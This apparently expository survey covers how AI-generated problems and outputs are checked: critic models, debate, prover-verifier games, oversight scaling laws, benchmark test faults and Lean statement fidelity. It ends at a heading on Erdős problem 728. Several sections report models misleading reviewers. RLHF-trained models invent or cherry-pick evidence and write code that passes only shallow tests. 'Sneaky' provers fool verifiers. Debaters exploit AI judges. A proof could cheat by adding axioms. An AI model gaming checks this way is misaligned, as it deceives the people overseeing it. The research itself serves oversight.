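McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic based on GPT-4 to find bugs in computer programs. To create known bugs, they paid programmers to insert subtle ones into programs ChatGPT had written. The programmers had to describe each bug and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then compared and rated critiques of the programs they had altered. The researchers trained the critic to write critiques that the programmers preferred.

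The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid programmers who reviewed the same code. The programmers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they often didn't know the software libraries. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's comments to a person's 63% of the time. But a person had already caught these bugs, so the comparison can't show whether the critic finds natural bugs that people miss.

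The group ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, the two methods would have found about the same number of bad ones, but people using the critic would have had to reread only that quarter.

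The critic's main drawback is false alarms. It reported invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did, and versions that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. Programmers who started from the critic's comments and deleted the bad ones raised fewer false alarms than the critic alone, and their reviews were more thorough than those of programmers working without it. In the residual fault rate, the critic raises d, and a person who can recognise invented bugs has to keep f from rising with it.

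The form of the help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This suggests that a critic would help reviewers of generated problems more by citing the line where a derivation fails than by announcing that the problem is faulty.

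### Debate

A single critique can itself be wrong, and the reviewer may not notice. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, gives another model a reason to point that out. It works as follows:

1. Two equally capable models, often copies of one model, receive a question and defend different answers.
2. Each presents an argument and attacks the other's, over several rounds.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
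4. If developers use debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

Suppose two models disagree about how many ways there are to tile a large floor with dominoes, and there are too many for the judge to count. One debater might show that the other's method gives four tilings for a floor of two squares by three. The judge can draw that floor and find only three. This takes a minute, and the judge doesn't have to check the full calculation.

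In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know the answer but must be able to settle the last small point in dispute. The judge's mistakes must not follow a pattern that a debater could learn to exploit. False claims must also be harder to defend than to refute, so that telling the truth is an advantage. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this last condition may fail. A model may recognise the right answer from patterns it cannot put into words, while a wrong answer has a tidy argument in its favour. Training would then reward the model for defending the wrong answer.

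Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates about stories did not help judges. Debate did help in later experiments where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

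In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave an initial verdict, then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or talked to a single copy. The single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half of the time. The models could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions.

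Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser had more influence than the average suggests. When it argued for the truth, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the correct answer, but when it argued for a falsehood, only 49% of those who had been right kept their answer.

This second case resembles a common way of checking generated problems. A faulty problem usually comes with a worked solution that supports the wrong reference answer, just as the adviser argued for the wrong answer. If reviewers of mathematics are as easily swayed, showing them the solution before they form their own view could make them miss many faults they would otherwise catch.

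Carro and colleagues tested stronger debaters on less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

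These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges. With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is uncertain by about ten points either way, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief, but weak evidence that it makes them reliable. Weighted voting among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but a reviewer who is wrong about a third of the time would still be of little use for a final check.

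When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The reverse was true in diverse panels. If reviewers of problems also tend to abandon correct minority views, a developer should record each reviewer's objections before the group meets.

Debate did not reliably help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

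### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game changes the solutions so that they become easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
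2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and a fresh verifier starts the next round.

The aim is a helpful prover and a verifier that are together complete and sound. The pair is complete if the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. It is sound if the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models can only approximate this, because nobody can try every way to fool the verifier.

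Kirchner and colleagues compared the result with a prover rewarded only for correct answers. That prover solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Paid reviewers with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before the training. After the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had at the start. More of the solutions were correct than at the start, but making them easy to check meant fewer were correct than with training for correctness alone.

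The method assumes that if a small model can check a solution, a person can too. This held for school problems in this experiment. The sneaky solutions also became harder for human reviewers to catch from round to round, although this result comes from a pilot study that the group considers possibly flawed. A sneaky prover could help measure how well reviewers catch faults, since it might supply planted faults that are more realistic than a changed sign.

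The verifier's size also mattered. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances fall as the overseen model becomes more capable. They had models play against each other, with one as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. They then gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

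1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a deficit of 200 points gives 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which doesn't necessarily rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues model the relation in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all. Above that level, its rating rises steadily, then levels off when there is nothing more to gain. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has greater general ability. Skill levels off in a similar way on problems with a quick and complete test, such as factorisations.

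Where there is no such test, the outlook was worse. The group calculated the chances for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so three links that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together only 73% of the time. For a general gap of 400 points, the calculated success rates were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
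|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Part of debate's apparent lead comes from chance, since a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat as theirs did, so more capable debaters were no better at misleading a given judge. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

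Models played every role, including overseer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a mathematician would catch a faulty problem. The more useful finding is that the rate of decline depends heavily on the task, so a developer would have to measure it for problem review itself.

### When the critic makes the same mistake

A critic built from the same model as the generator may miss the same faults that the generator makes. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to do both jobs, and expected any information the generator had about its mistakes to be available to the critic too. This doesn't help with mistakes that the model fails to recognise in either role. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate problems are faulty, and the critic catches 25 but misses the other 15 because the model doesn't recognise those faults in either role. A reviewer who relies on the critic will accept 75 problems,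 15 of them faulty, and running the same critic again won't find those 15.

The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, so a model can find some of its own errors. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty did. This trend was less clear on their artificial tasks, and they saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

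"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" reports that models could often tell that a summary was poor without being able to name the flaw, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A warning that doesn't name the flaw gives a non-expert nothing to confirm, though a developer could still use it to decide which problems to send to an expert.

Using a critic from a different model should help, as the prover-verifier results suggest. But different models share mistakes too, as the MathQ-Verify experiments showed.

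### Errors that neither debater can locate

Debate has a related weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may present an argument so long that the opponent cannot find the error, even though they can tell there is one.

If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the conclusion is more likely unsupported than not. But any particular step the honest debater challenges is almost certainly right, so the judge sees the objection fail. The honest debater can still complain that "there must be an error somewhere", but an opponent could say the same about a sound long argument, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

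Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered in 2025 with a form of debate in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely they are. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), these recursive debates remain sound under certain conditions, despite obfuscated arguments. The result is theoretical, and it would be useful to know how often real mathematical disputes meet those conditions. The debates in the human experiments on COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft were too short to test this.

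### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Training on human approval can make a model's faults harder to notice without making them rarer. Training a generator on accepted questions carries the same risk. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with questions about long stories and with programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards responses that people approve of. In practice, a program usually predicts that approval instead of people giving it directly.

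The group compared models' answers before and after such training. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer to a story question was correct, and ten minutes to judge a program. The training barely made the answers more accurate, but people judged them correct more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, story questions, reward from general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
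| Wrong judgements, story questions, reward from judgements of this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong judgements, programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong story answers accepted, reward from judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |

In the last row, the reviewers' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. If 40% of the items in a pool were faulty and reviewers rejected no sound ones, that drop would raise the share of accepted items that are faulty from 21% to 30%, even though the generator made no more errors.

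The programming experiment shows how this happens. In a pilot, reviewers checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. It learned to write programs that passed the tests reviewers tend to write but failed harder ones. Its programs also became less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. On the story questions, the model learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly.

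One objection is that the reviewers had very little time and the models were small even for 2024. Reviewers with an hour per program would surely have caught more. But a time limit is one way to simulate reviewers checking work that is too hard for them, and another hour won't necessarily help someone who can't follow a proof.

Developers could also train against the problem by rewarding answers that survive a debate or a sneaky prover. The evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the AI judge. In another 2026 experiment, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback.

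### FindTheFlaws

Most of these experiments record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. But a reviewer can reject a faulty problem for a bad reason, and the same reasoning may fail on the next problem. The published version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides correct and flawed solutions to test for this. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. Hard2Verify offers similar labels for harder mathematics.

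The collection covers medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Some of the flaws are models' own mistakes, and experts or models inserted the others on purpose. The group asked models released up to 2025 to label solutions as flawed or not and to describe any error. The table shows how often the best model described the same error as the experts.

| Solutions | Best model | Human baseline |
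|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | None |
| University mathematics | 87% | None |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (three clinicians) |

The fifth row matters most for critiques. Models and experienced programmers usually fail to notice when a critic rightly says that a program is broken but gives the wrong reason. The human score may be low partly because the experts didn't agree on what the error was.

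GPT-4o was about as good as some stronger models at telling flawed science solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at naming the flaw. A developer who chose a critic only for its accuracy at telling the two apart might pick one that gives reviewers little they can confirm. The scores for naming the flaw depend on another model's judgment of whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

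FindTheFlaws could be used to test whether people find more flaws with a model's help, but it doesn't report such a test. The best models also equalled or beat the human baseline on most of the tasks, so studying models that exceed their reviewers would require harder material.

### The reliance on known answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, or knew of a flaw.

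| Experiment | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Published answer keys |
| Saunders and colleagues | Writers recorded the flaws they put in |
| McAleese and colleagues | Programmers inserted the bugs, or had already found them |
| Rahman and colleagues | Experts had checked the claims against research papers |
| Carro and colleagues | The researchers wrote one true and one false statement |
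| Kirchner and colleagues | School problems with stored answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers from untimed readers, and full sets of tests |

The exception is the part of McAleese and colleagues' study that used "flawless" training data, where the standard was a second person's opinion.

Experimenters need known answers to measure the reviewers' mistakes, so the experiments are limited to questions that someone could already settle. Reviewers who do well on such questions with a model's help might do worse on research problems, where the model is less reliable and an expert may be unable to confirm its objections.

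Prover-verifier training also needs known answers to calculate rewards. If a generated problem has a wrong reference answer, the training process trains the verifier to accept solutions that reach that answer.

The debates also gave the judge exactly one true statement and one false one. A faulty problem may have no right answer, like the rectangle of area 360 whose sides cannot exist. If two debaters defended different values for its perimeter, both would be wrong, but the judge would still have to pick one. Debates used to check problems would need at least a third position, that the problem is unsound.

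Corrected benchmarks can be used to test whether a model critic helps reviewers with harder problems. FrontierMath's original version contains many faults that expert reviewers missed and Epoch AI has since identified. Researchers could mix those problems with sound ones, give them to mathematicians who haven't seen the corrections, and provide half of the mathematicians with a critic. This would measure how often each group detects faults that weren't planted in research-level problems, though only faults that someone has since found.

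## Programming problems checked by running code

A reviewer of a mathematics problem has to follow an argument, with or without a model's help. For a programming problem, a computer can do part of the checking by running a stored solution on thousands of inputs and comparing the outputs with those of another program.

Contest problems suit this approach best. A contestant writes a program that reads an input and prints an output within a time limit. The program counts as right if it passes a hidden set of tests, which serves as the reference answer. A developer who wants a model to write such problems needs a clear statement, legal inputs, correct outputs and a program to compare outputs.

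### How AutoCode builds its tests

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, had language models produce all of these. The system, which is a different project from AutoCodeBench, makes three kinds of program:

1. The validator decides whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The model writes 40 trial inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a limit. It then writes three candidate validators, and the system keeps the one that classifies the most trial inputs correctly.
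2. The generator produces the test inputs. Some cover every small case, some are random or extreme, and some make inefficient programs run out of time. The validator discards any illegal ones.
3. The checker compares a contestant's output with that of the reference solution, which takes some care when several outputs are acceptable. The system again picks the best of three candidates on 40 trial cases.

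One contest problem shows why the validator matters. It asks for two perpendicular line segments of at least a given length inside a box, and guarantees that a solution exists. A 4 by 4 box with length 5 is a legal input, because the diagonal is about 5.66. The same box with length 6 is illegal, and a correct program might crash on it. Without a validator, that input could get into the tests and cause them to reject the program. But the model also labels the 40 trial inputs as legal or illegal, so if it gets a limit wrong, those inputs may not expose the mistake.

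Zhou and colleagues tried the method on existing problems whose official verdicts they knew. On 7,538 problems, the generated tests agreed with the official verdict on 91.1% of human submissions, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method. The tests accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 14.1% of the correct ones. On 720 recent problems, for which a stronger model wrote the tests, agreement was 98.7%. The paper's abstract compares this figure with the earlier method's 81%, but the fair comparison is 91.1% with 81.0%, because those two figures come from the same problems.

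### Comparing a fast solution with an exhaustive one

AutoCode creates a new problem from an existing seed problem by having the model add, remove or change a condition. Eight human problem setters told Zhou and colleagues that they often work this way too. The model also writes an efficient solution, which becomes the reference solution, and a slow one that tries every possibility and is therefore less likely to be wrong. The system runs both on the generated tests and accepts the problem only if their outputs agree wherever the slow program finishes in time.

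Suppose a problem gives a row of numbers and asks for the largest sum that uses no two adjacent numbers. The efficient program adds up every other number, starting once from the first and once from the second, and prints the larger sum. For the row 5, 1, 1, 5, it gets 6 both times. The slow program tries every allowed choice and finds 10, the sum of the two ends. The outputs differ, so the system rejects the problem, even though the problem is sound and only the efficient program is wrong.

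Now suppose the statement places the numbers in a circle, so that the first and last are neighbours, but both programs treat them as a row. This time the efficient program uses a correct method for rows, so the two programs agree on every input and the system accepts the problem. For 5, 1, 1, 5, both print 10, but the right answer is 6 because the two 5s are neighbours. The tests will reject correct solutions to the problem as stated. A reader could find the mistake by working through this example on paper.

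Trying every possibility protects against errors in a clever method. It protects less against a misreading of the problem, because both programs depend on which numbers count as neighbours, and both could have that wrong.

Errors that appear only on large inputs can also go undetected. A computer can quickly try all of the roughly one million ways to choose from 20 numbers, but no computer could try every choice from 100. Suppose the efficient program stores its sum in a format that fails above about 2.1 billion, and no number in the list exceeds a million. The sum can pass that limit only if the list has thousands of numbers, and the slow program can't finish a list that long to produce an output for comparison.

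According to Zhou and colleagues, the comparison filtered out 27% of the problems and raised the share with a correct reference solution from 86% to 94%. Of every 100 problems, then, 14 start with a wrong reference solution, and about 4 of the 73 left after the comparison still have one. The comparison therefore removes about 10 of the 14, or roughly 70%, but it also discards about 17 of the 86 problems whose reference solution was right. A right solution can fail the comparison if the slow program, the checker or a test input is wrong. Losing a fifth of the good problems matters little when a model can write more, but a 6% error rate is fairly high for an answer key.

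It may also be an underestimate, because the published rubric counts a solution as correct if its core idea is right, even if the code has minor errors. That standard is reasonable for judging an idea but lenient for a program whose outputs will be the reference answers.

### Programs that share a mistake

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. They repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programmers independently implemented the same specification for a missile-defence program. This time, AI agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. The 48 programs that passed a short trial then ran on a million random inputs.

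If the programs had failed independently, at least two of them would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification required them to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. The faulty programs used the circle that passes through all three instead. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13.

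Comparing programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority output of three programs at a time, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million inputs. But the worst trios failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each. AutoCode has the same model write both solutions, which makes it more likely that both rest on the same misreading of the problem, although asking for two different methods should reduce other shared errors.

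### What the expert raters found

Competitive programmers of Grandmaster level, roughly the top 0.3%, rated AutoCode's problems for quality, novelty and difficulty. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many took part. The programmers judged 61.6% of the problems good enough for training a language model and 3.2% good enough for the leading international contests. Among problems that had passed the comparison of the two solutions, over 80% were good enough for training. The two training figures are consistent if the 61.6% is a share of all the problems the model generated, because 73% of those pass the comparison and 61.6 is about 84% of 73. About 23% of the problems had some novel or creative element, and most of the rest combined familiar techniques.

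In about 4.2% of cases, the model wrote a solvable problem that it could not solve itself. Developers most want such problems when they need to challenge a strong model, but AutoCode discards them. If the model's efficient solution is wrong, the two outputs differ, just as they might for a problem that makes no sense. Zhou and colleagues note that finding these problems among the rejects currently takes a lot of expert work.

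The example they print also has a fault. Two rival chains want to open restaurants at the junctions of a road network. Restaurants at neighbouring junctions must belong to the same chain, and restaurants two steps apart must belong to different chains. Each chain needs at least one restaurant, and the total should be as large as possible. For five junctions in a line, the sample answer has three restaurants, but four are possible, with one chain at the first two junctions, the other at the last two and nothing in the middle. The only restaurants two steps apart are then at the second and fourth junctions, and they belong to different chains. A contestant who understood the rules would get a different answer from the sample and might conclude that they had misread the problem.

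Models were also poor judges of which problems were good. Ratings by o3, an OpenAI model, correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.07 for quality and 0.11 for novelty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On quality, the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.71, and o3's correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72. A developer who consulted both models would therefore see as much agreement as between two experts, even though the models' ratings hardly relate to what experts think. The models' estimates of difficulty were a slightly better guide to the experts' quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.18. Newer models may do better.

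### Tests from real software projects

A contest problem is short, and its author writes tests for that problem alone, while tests for real software usually have another purpose. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a report of a bug or missing feature, and the model has to change the code to resolve it. The project's developers wrote the tests, some of them along with their own fix. People wrote both the reports and the tests, so the problems are not machine-generated, but they show what tests can miss.

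By design, the developers' fix passes all the tests, and the unchanged code fails some of them. Running the code can confirm both facts, but not that the tests require what the report describes.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. To pass the tests, the model's code must display a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers agreed on in a later discussion. The model is not given the tests or the discussion.

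To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Each developer had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers independently rated whether each task's report gave enough information and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any one of the three raised a serious objection, and acknowledged that this rule probably removed some good tasks too. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500 for the new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

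### What the screening missed

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its own benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

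- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that the description did not specify. One test imports a function by the name "get_annotation", which appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features. One project had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

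OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and any difficulty filter favours faulty tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty after three developers had approved every task.

The screeners may still have caught most of the faulty tasks. If 16% of the roughly 540 tasks they accepted were faulty, they missed about 88. If the 1,160 or so tasks they removed were all faulty, they caught 1,160 out of 1,248, or 93%. The true rate must be lower, since some removals were mistaken and the audit did not look for faults in the other 362 tasks. Even at 93%, about one in six accepted tasks would be faulty, because nearly three quarters of the original tasks were.

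Some of those 362 tasks may be faulty too, because a model can pass an unfair test from memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced this setting.

### SWE-bench Pro

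OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI's benchmark of longer tasks. It has 731 public tasks, each with a specification written by people. Leading models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks by comparing the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers were meant to reach their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. Neither review covered the 445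 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimates leave out any faults in those tasks.

OpenAI carried out both audits, and the benchmarks measure its models among others, so it benefits if people blame the tasks for its models' failures. A later review involving Scale AI found a similar problem. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, after 23 engineers had spent 404 hours, or about two hours per task, on the 200 tasks that their last audits had flagged.

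| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never mention | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests leave part of the work unchecked, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| The grading software or its environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

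The total of 480 tasks is 66% of the benchmark, more than double OpenAI's 30%, but about half of these tasks had only a fault in the grading software or environment, which a developer can often fix without changing the problem. The top three rows, where the tests and the instructions do not match, add up to 190 tasks, or 26%.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A test can also be too weak. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a programmer has to add functions that save and retrieve data. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a version that saved and retrieved nothing would pass. The 2024 screeners had no separate question about weak tests and could report them only in a free-text field.

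*SWE-ABS*, a 2026 project, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified. It added tests for code that the existing tests never ran. It also had a model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, about 20%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) adds that all 30 AI systems compared changed rank.

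Adding tests can also cause the opposite fault, rejecting a correct solution because it works differently from the developers' own fix. Before measuring these results, the *SWE-ABS* team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the developers' fix, and revised or removed those tests. Some of the 2,184 rejections could still be wrong.

### Whether the tests match the task

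Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes the tests and every other solution fails. A computer can run any given solution, but someone has to decide whether it follows the instructions. In AutoCode, agreement between two programs can't show this, because both may misread the problem in the same way. In SWE-bench, the developers' fix can't show it either, because the tests came with the fix.

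Running models' solutions can still show a reviewer where to look. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a program lists the applications on a computer. Two AI systems followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". When Dan and colleagues had a model examine failures like this one, it flagged 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of the instructions, tests and fixes had missed. Engineers had to judge the flags from both audits and rejected those on 45 of the 200 tasks. Most of the rejected flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

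To check a repaired task, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer write a solution from the new instructions, without seeing the original task or the developers' fix. They kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. The same method would expose the flaw in the circle problem, because someone working only from the statement would print 6 and the tests require 10.

A successful blind solution shows that the instructions gave at least one competent reader enough information. It doesn't show that the tests reject wrong solutions, so a reviewer also has to write a few plausible wrong ones and run them. Both checks need someone who can do the task. If no available programmer can solve the problem, a reviewer can still compare the tests with the statement line by line, but a requirement that seems obvious to someone reading the tests may be one that no solver could have guessed.

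## Formal proofs, where people check only the statement

A computer can run a program against its tests but can't determine whether the tests match the task. Mathematicians have a similar problem with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether a proof is valid, however long it is and whoever wrote it. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem, a property called statement fidelity.

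### What Lean checks

A person or a model writes a formal statement and then a proof of it, using Mathlib, a shared library that defines objects such as prime numbers and graphs. The writer can use commands that search for the next step automatically, but these commands must produce a complete chain of elementary steps. A program called the kernel accepts this chain only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the kernel's acceptance establishes only that the exact statement follows from the declared axioms and library. It doesn't show that the statement captures the intended problem, or that the result is new.

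A model that is rewarded for accepted proofs might get around the kernel by adding the conjecture as an axiom, or by redefining "prime" so that the statement becomes obvious. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, blocks both tricks. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition the statement depends on, with a trusted copy. It also permits only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. But people have to check that the trusted copy is right.

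A single missing condition can ruin it. The Erdős–Straus conjecture claims that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is a sum of three different fractions 1/x + 1/y + 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For example, 4/13 = 1/4 + 1/18 + 1/468. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Suppose a formal version asks for three different whole numbers but leaves out "positive". It then allows negative numbers, and also zero, because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. The difficult cases of the real conjecture are numbers of the form n = 4k + 1, and in the formal version one line deals with them all:

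4/(4k + 1) = 1/k − 1/(k(4k + 1)) + 1/0

For n = 13, k is 3, and the right-hand side is 1/3 − 1/39 + 0 = 12/39 = 4/13. The other values of n are just as easy. Lean would correctly accept this proof because the statement as written is true, but the proof would have no bearing on the Erdős–Straus conjecture.

### Checking the question instead of the answer

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues that formal proofs offer a route to scalable oversight, in which people check the question and a machine checks the answer. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long and intricate for most people to audit, but the statement is short: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone wrote the proof in Lean, a reader would only have to confirm that the formal statement matches this one.

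Formal proofs would greatly help a reviewer who can neither solve a problem nor follow its solution, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof. The reviewer then has to catch only faults in the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

Miranda acknowledges that translating mathematics into Lean is hard, and writes that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". He also accepts that reviewers must understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, so a careless reader can still miss an error. Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable example because its statement involves only addition and powers. A statement about exotic spheres depends on many layers of definitions, and an error in any of them could do as much damage as the missing "positive".

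A reader can compare a formal version of Fermat's theorem with the claim Fermat wrote down. But if a model invents a problem directly in Lean, there is no original to compare it with. The reviewer has to decide whether the formal statement is a question worth answering, and an accepted proof doesn't help with that decision.

### Erdős problem 728

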